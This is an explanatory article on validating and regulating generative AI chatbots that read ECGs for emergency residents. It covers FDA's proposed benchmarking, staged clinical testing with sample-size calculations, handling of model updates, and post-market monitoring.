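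An ECG tool that writes "atrial fibrillation, ventricular rate 110" doesn't direct any action, and if it is wrong, an overread will often arrive in time to prevent much harm. A tool that tells a resident whether to call the catheter laboratory, where cardiologists reopen blocked arteries, ranks higher on both axes. It directs an action that can't wait for an overread, and a wrong "no" could be fatal.

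The rhythm tool may be riskier than its position suggests. The law firm WSGR reports that FDA thinks software that only measures or processes a signal can still carry significant risk if users can't judge whether the output is correct. The same output may also carry a different risk for a generalist than for a specialist, so the rhythm tool is riskier for a resident who can't find small P waves than for a cardiologist. Adding "discuss with a cardiologist" wouldn't make the second tool less directive, because FDA would judge the substance of the advice.

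A chatbot can move from one position to the other within a conversation. For example, a resident might ask about the rhythm, then the ST segments, then whether to call the catheter laboratory. FDA would assess realistic conversations like this, so a developer that allows follow-up questions should expect to test its product to the standard of the second tool.

The grid doesn't specify how much evidence each position requires. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also wants FDA to count the harm from sending too many patients for care as well as too few. Both matter for the catheter laboratory, where a team called out for a false alarm may be unavailable to the next patient.

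### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

FDA proposes testing this software the way medicine tests doctors, without covering every case it might meet. The first part is benchmarking, or standard tests that involve no patient care. These tests cover safety, clinical proficiency and how well performance carries over to new conditions, with an extra category for software that performs tasks on its own. The ten elements Innolitics lists include several known weaknesses of ECG chatbots, such as false confidence, measurement errors and inconsistent answers on repeated runs.

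A developer would have to test the finished device rather than only the underlying model, because the device's prompts, filters and user interface can each change what the user sees.

The second part is clinical confirmation. FDA describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation on data from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs during live care but clinicians don't see its output (the silent mode of the Korean emergency department study).
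3. Standardised patient interactions, with trained actors.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

FDA wouldn't require a prospective study of every device, and it hasn't specified sample sizes. Lenz (2026) points out a more basic omission in *Regulating a Moving Target*: FDA's paper doesn't explain how developers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. A developer can set both the sample size and the acceptance criteria if the device's use is narrow enough.

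### A staged plan for residents and chest pain

Suppose the tool is for emergency residents reading the ECGs of adults with chest pain before a senior doctor has seen the tracing. The developer could build its case for deployment in six stages.

| Stage | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed claims and exclusions | What must the tool get right, and for which patients? |
| Stored ECGs from several sites | Does it read accurately at hospitals that supplied no training data? |
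| Repeated runs | Will a resident who asks once get the answer that the tests measured? |
| Silent use | Does it stay accurate on every eligible patient who arrives? |
| Reader experiment | Do residents make better decisions with it, including when it is wrong? |
| Prospective trial | Do patients get the right treatment sooner? |

The early stages are cheap and put no patient at risk, so a tool that fails one of them should go back to its developer before anyone pays for the next stage.

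The developer starts by listing the claims that every report must contain, even when the findings are normal. For chest pain, these could be the rate, the rhythm, the QRS duration, the QTc with its formula, and whether the ECG suggests an acutely blocked artery. The developer also lists the ECGs that the software should not read, which could include those from children and those with paced rhythms or loose or reversed leads. The software has to detect these cases and decline to read them, because a warning in the manual won't help a resident who doesn't recognise a paced rhythm.

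Each claim also needs a limit on acceptable error, which depends on what the resident will do next. The table takes the rates for ChatGPT 5.2 and Queen of Hearts from Akar and colleagues' angiography comparison and applies them to 1,000 patients with chest pain, 30 of whom have a blocked artery. The ranges use the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| | 54.2% sensitivity, 91.7% specificity | 95.8% sensitivity, 66.7% specificity |
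|---|---|---|
| Missed blockages | 14 (8 to 20) | 1 (0 to 6) |
| False alarms | 81 (2 to 373) | 323 (96 to 631) |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 17% | 8% |

The second tool would find 12 or 13 more blockages, with about 19 extra false alarms for each extra one it found. It would sound an alarm for about a third of all patients. That could be acceptable if the alarm means "show this ECG to a senior doctor now", which takes a minute or two. But no hospital could call out its catheter laboratory that often. The wording of the claim therefore has to be settled before the limit on false alarms is set.

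These rates come from only 36 selected ECGs, so they can't predict how either tool would perform in an ordinary department. Queen of Hearts had a sensitivity of 52% in Swedish emergency departments. At that sensitivity, it would miss about 14 of the 30, the same number as the first column shows for the chatbot.

### How many stored ECGs are enough

The number of blockages needed to estimate sensitivity with a given precision is approximately:

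n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 2.5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.000625, or about 292 patients with a blockage. If 3% of patients with chest pain have a blockage, the developer needs about 9,700 patients with chest pain.

Archives make this easier, because a team can find 292 blockages in the angiography records of several hospitals without waiting for them to occur. But those records leave out patients whose blockage nobody suspected, and those patients' ECGs are probably the hardest to read. To estimate the false alarm rate, the team also needs a separate series of consecutive patients with chest pain. The ECGs should be recent and unpublished, because test cases may otherwise have appeared in the model's training data. Innolitics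 notes that FDA names this problem, called data contamination, as a weakness of public benchmarks.

Overall sensitivity can be 95% even when sensitivity is much lower in one group of patients. Viz HCM, for instance, was less sensitive in women than in men. If a third of the 292 blockages were in women, the margin of error for women would be about 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 for all patients. Reducing it to 2.5 would take 292 women with blockages, and so about 29,000 patients in all. A developer can't recruit that many patients for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and ECG machine, so it should choose the groups where failure is most plausible, collect extra cases from them and publish the confidence interval for each. These groups should include patients with left bundle branch block, which distorts the ST segment.

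A tool can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss blockages in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n blockages is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. A tool that misses none of 50 blockages could therefore have a miss rate of up to about 6%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 blockages without a miss.

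### Repeated runs of each ECG

Running the same 50 ECGs six times produces 300 answers from only 50 patients, so it doesn't supply those 300 cases, and the limit stays at about 6%. Repetition does show how much the answers to the same ECG vary by chance.

Suppose a patient has a blockage, and a tool reports it in three of five runs on the same ECG. A study that scores the majority answer counts this as a success, but a resident who asks once has a 40% chance of being told there is no blockage. The developer should therefore report sensitivity for single runs and the share of blockages that the tool found on every run. FDA's proposed reliability benchmark also covers paraphrased requests, changes in the order of the inputs and long conversations. For ECGs, the developer should also test a second scan of the same page and page layouts from several manufacturers.

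If answers vary too much between runs on the same ECG, the developer can have the product run the model several times and show the resident the combined result. That combined system is then the device, so the later stages of testing have to use it.

### Silent use on every patient

Silent use covers every eligible patient, whereas stored ECGs have usually been selected. Failed uploads, refusals and answers that arrive after the ten-minute target count against the tool, because a resident would have had no help in those cases.

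A department that sees 30 patients with chest pain a day would need almost 11 months to reach 9,700. Ten such departments would need about a month, plus time for follow-up, and comparing them would also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. Most patients won't have angiography, so the researchers need to follow them up with repeated blood tests for heart muscle damage and a check some weeks later for heart attacks or deaths. Without this, a blockage that both the tool and the doctors missed would count as a correct negative.

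Cardiologists can also score a sample of reports claim by claim, without knowing which system produced each one. FDA suggests that adjudicators be independent of both the device's developer and the model's supplier, and would apply the same standard to a language model used as a grader.

Silent use is ethically difficult because a patient could be harmed if the tool reports a blockage that the doctors have missed and the result stays hidden. The hospital can have a cardiologist outside the treating team review each such disagreement within minutes and call the ward if the blockage looks real. This slightly changes the care under study, but the tool's original answer remains on record for the accuracy analysis.

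The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked FDA for examples of when evidence from shadow mode, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, would be enough for a decision. It could be enough for a rhythm tool if a cardiologist will soon overread the ECG. It is not enough for a tool that advises on sending patients to the catheter laboratory, because residents who never see the advice can't be tested on whether they would follow it when it is bad.

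### Residents using the tool

A reader experiment with planted errors can measure how the tool's mistakes affect residents' decisions. Researchers could randomise residents to read the same ECGs with or without the tool and ask what they see and what they would do next. The errors should include omissions, such as a report with the ST finding deleted, and should be rare enough that residents don't become unusually suspicious. If 60 residents each read 40 ECGs with the tool, and two of the 40 carry a dangerous error, the experiment yields 120 readings made with bad advice. These provide less information than 120 independent observations because the same residents and ECGs recur. Different residents should therefore get errors on different ECGs.

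WSGR reports that FDA is considering whether to assess the clinician and the AI as a team, and whether to compare the device with the care patients would get without it. If a resident could normally phone a senior colleague, that comparison should allow the call.

Standardised patients could make the test more realistic. An actor would describe chest pain, a nurse would hand over the ECG, and other staff would interrupt, as they do on a shift. Staging this for 40 ECGs would be expensive, but five or six would be practical and would show whether residents still look at the tracing when they are busy.

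### A trial and rules for stopping it

The final stage is a study of how patients are treated. Hospitals could take turns using the tool for set periods in random order, since a resident who has used it for a month may read ECGs differently without it. A suitable main outcome is the share of patients with a blocked artery for whom the resident calls for help within ten minutes of the ECG.

Suppose this share is 65% without the tool, and the developer hopes for 80%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 136 blockages per group, or roughly 9,100 patients with chest pain in total. In practice it would need more, because patients treated in the same hospital and period tend to receive similar care. Detecting a fall in mortality from 8% to 6% among patients with blockages would take a much larger trial, with about 2,550 of these patients per group, or 170,000 patients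 with chest pain in total. A trial of one tool will therefore probably have to rely on time to treatment, the number of unnecessary calls, and the number of patients sent home with a blocked artery.

Before the trial starts, an independent safety board should agree on rules for stopping it. If the acceptable miss rate is 5%, a tool that just meets that limit would miss about three of the first 60 blockages on average. It would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight misses are good grounds to stop. However, a tool with a true miss rate of 15% would still have about a 30% chance of passing, so the board should check again after later groups of patients, using limits adjusted for the repeated checks.

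Some events should pause the trial without any calculation, such as an unannounced change of model, or the discharge of a patient with a blocked artery after the tool wrote that the ECG showed no sign of one.

### Reporting each stage

Four reporting standards cover most of this plan. Each lists what a published study must disclose, and a study can comply with one and still be weak.

| Standard | Stage | What a reader of an ECG study should be able to find |
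|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Stored ECGs and silent use | Where the test data came from, how they relate to the training data, and the reference standard |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Every stage that uses a language model | The exact model, the prompts and settings, and how people or software graded the text |
| DECIDE-AI | First use in live care, before a large trial | Who used the tool, how they used it, what went wrong and whether the tool changed during the study |
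| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | The version tested, how staff handled inputs and outputs, and an analysis of errors |

The Göttingen study couldn't record the exact model versions, so no later team can repeat its test on the same models. If a later team gets a different result, it can't tell whether the cause is a difference in patients or a model update.

### When the supplier changes the model

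Every result in the plan applies to one combination of model, prompt, settings and image processing. The developer should fix the exact model version by contract and record it with each report. This would guard against the kind of silent rerouting that caused the Göttingen study to lose its Grok-4 results. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so the contract also needs a notice period long enough to test a replacement while the old version is still running.

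Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling changes to a device. The manufacturer might only have to document some changes in its own quality system, but would need FDA's authorisation before making others. A predetermined change control plan agreed with FDA could let a manufacturer make certain expected changes without a new application. FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model supplier would give the agency confidential information for device makers to cite. According to Innolitics, this could include a commitment to notify device makers of updates.

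For an ECG tool, a change plan could require the new version to read the same private set of ECGs as the old one. The comparison should cover individual patients as well as totals, because two versions with the same total can miss different people. Suppose each version misses 15 of 292 blockages, but only five of the missed patients are the same. Sensitivity is the same, yet the new version misses ten patients whom the old one caught. Before the hospital switches, cardiologists should look for a pattern in those ten, such as blockages in one artery.

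After that, the new version needs repeated runs and a short period of silent use. If the text is now longer, more confidently worded or arranged differently, the developer should also repeat the reader experiment, because residents may respond differently to the same findings.

Innolitics proposed in 2024 that developers automatically rerun a fixed test every night and compare the results. With stored ECGs, this should quickly reveal a substantial change in the model, even if nobody announced it. It can't reveal a change in the patients or the hospital's ECG machines, because the test ECGs stay the same.

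### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device reaches the market if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could consist of repeated benchmarking, review of sampled reports by independent clinicians, and statistical checks for declining performance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper and that the advice varied widely.

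Innolitics, which has a commercial interest because it helps companies get such devices authorised, argues for exchanging some of the evidence required before release for monitoring afterwards. It says the cost of a study before release can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that the study covers one model version and one group of patients, while monitoring covers the versions and patients that matter and can find failures nobody predicted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in its October comments for requirements that rise gradually with risk and take account of controls after release as well as evidence before it.

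Delaying deployment can also harm patients. In the angiography comparison, residents missed 37.5% of blockages. At that rate, residents in a hospital group with 300 blockages a year would miss about 112, while a tool with 95% sensitivity would miss 15. If residents followed such a tool every time, delaying it for a year would leave almost 100 more blockages unrecognised at first reading.

Clinicians and hospitals worry about who would carry the risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have urged FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association warned in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that existing device rules don't fully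 account for invented findings and declining performance. It also asked FDA to address shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Small hospitals without a cardiologist, which have the most to gain from the tool, also have the fewest people to monitor it.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices and has been reluctant to follow through.

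Reviewing a random sample of reports would be a slow way to detect a rising miss rate. If clinicians review 200 randomly chosen reports a month, about six will come from patients with a blocked artery. At a miss rate of 5%, the reviewers would see about one missed blockage every three months. If the rate doubled, they would see one about every seven weeks, and could easily take a year or more to notice the change. It is much better to retrieve the first ECG report of everyone who turns out to have a blocked artery. In the hospital group with 300 blockages a year, reviewers would then see 30 misses a year instead of 15 if the miss rate doubled.

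Even this method finds errors only after residents have relied on them. Suppose the group adopts a tool that it believes has 95% sensitivity, but the true figure is 54%. The tool would miss about 11 blockages in the first month instead of one, and a careful review would probably reveal the problem. A month of silent use would reveal it too, without exposing those patients to false reassurance. Running the silent period at several hospitals at once would also answer most of the objection about delay.

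It is therefore reasonable for monitoring after deployment to replace some earlier testing of a rhythm tool whose output a cardiologist will check within a day. For a tool that advises residents on blocked arteries, monitoring should be required in addition to silent use and a reader experiment. Monitoring is most useful for problems that no affordable study can settle beforehand, such as rare errors and the effects of later updates.

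### Validated statements or open prose

The plan so far depends on a fixed list of claims, but a chatbot can write anything. A developer could use separate software to block all statements except those that have passed testing, perhaps 30 of them. The language model would still choose which statements apply and arrange them into readable sentences. Each statement would have its own error rate, which a hospital could compare before and after an update.

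Testing 30 findings with 292 positive cases each is expensive, but it takes at most 8,760 positive ECGs, and fewer if some show several findings. For a finding present in one patient in 1,000, the developer would need ECGs from about 292,000 patients to collect enough cases. Cases of rare findings would therefore have to come from archives, or the results for those findings would have wider margins of error.

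Open prose has advantages. A patient with chest pain may have ECG signs of dangerously high potassium, which prose can report but a list written for heart attacks might omit. Prose can also explain how two findings relate, and it lets the resident ask a question. A tool that refuses too often could also lead residents to use a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested for reading ECGs. FDA's proposed benchmarks count excessive refusal as a failure for similar reasons.

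A low overall rate of dangerous errors is reassuring about ordinary ECGs but gives little information about the unusual ones for which a resident most needs help. This weakens another argument that supporters of open prose can make, that evaluators can measure this rate instead of testing every possible sentence. If cardiologists read 3,000 complete reports and find no critical error, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But only about 90 of those reports would concern a patient with a blocked artery, and for those patients the rate could still be as high as 3.3%. A sentence that the model writes once in 5,000 reports would more likely than not be missing from the sample.

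For residents assessing chest pain, the restricted version is the safer choice. Its list of statements should include a warning such as "This ECG has an abnormality outside the tool's scope; show it to a senior doctor now." Evaluators can test this warning like any other statement, by submitting ECGs with rare conditions and counting how often it appears. The warning wouldn't identify the high potassium, but it would give the resident a reason to show the tracing to someone who might recognise it. A cardiologist who can check each sentence against the tracing could reasonably use the open version.
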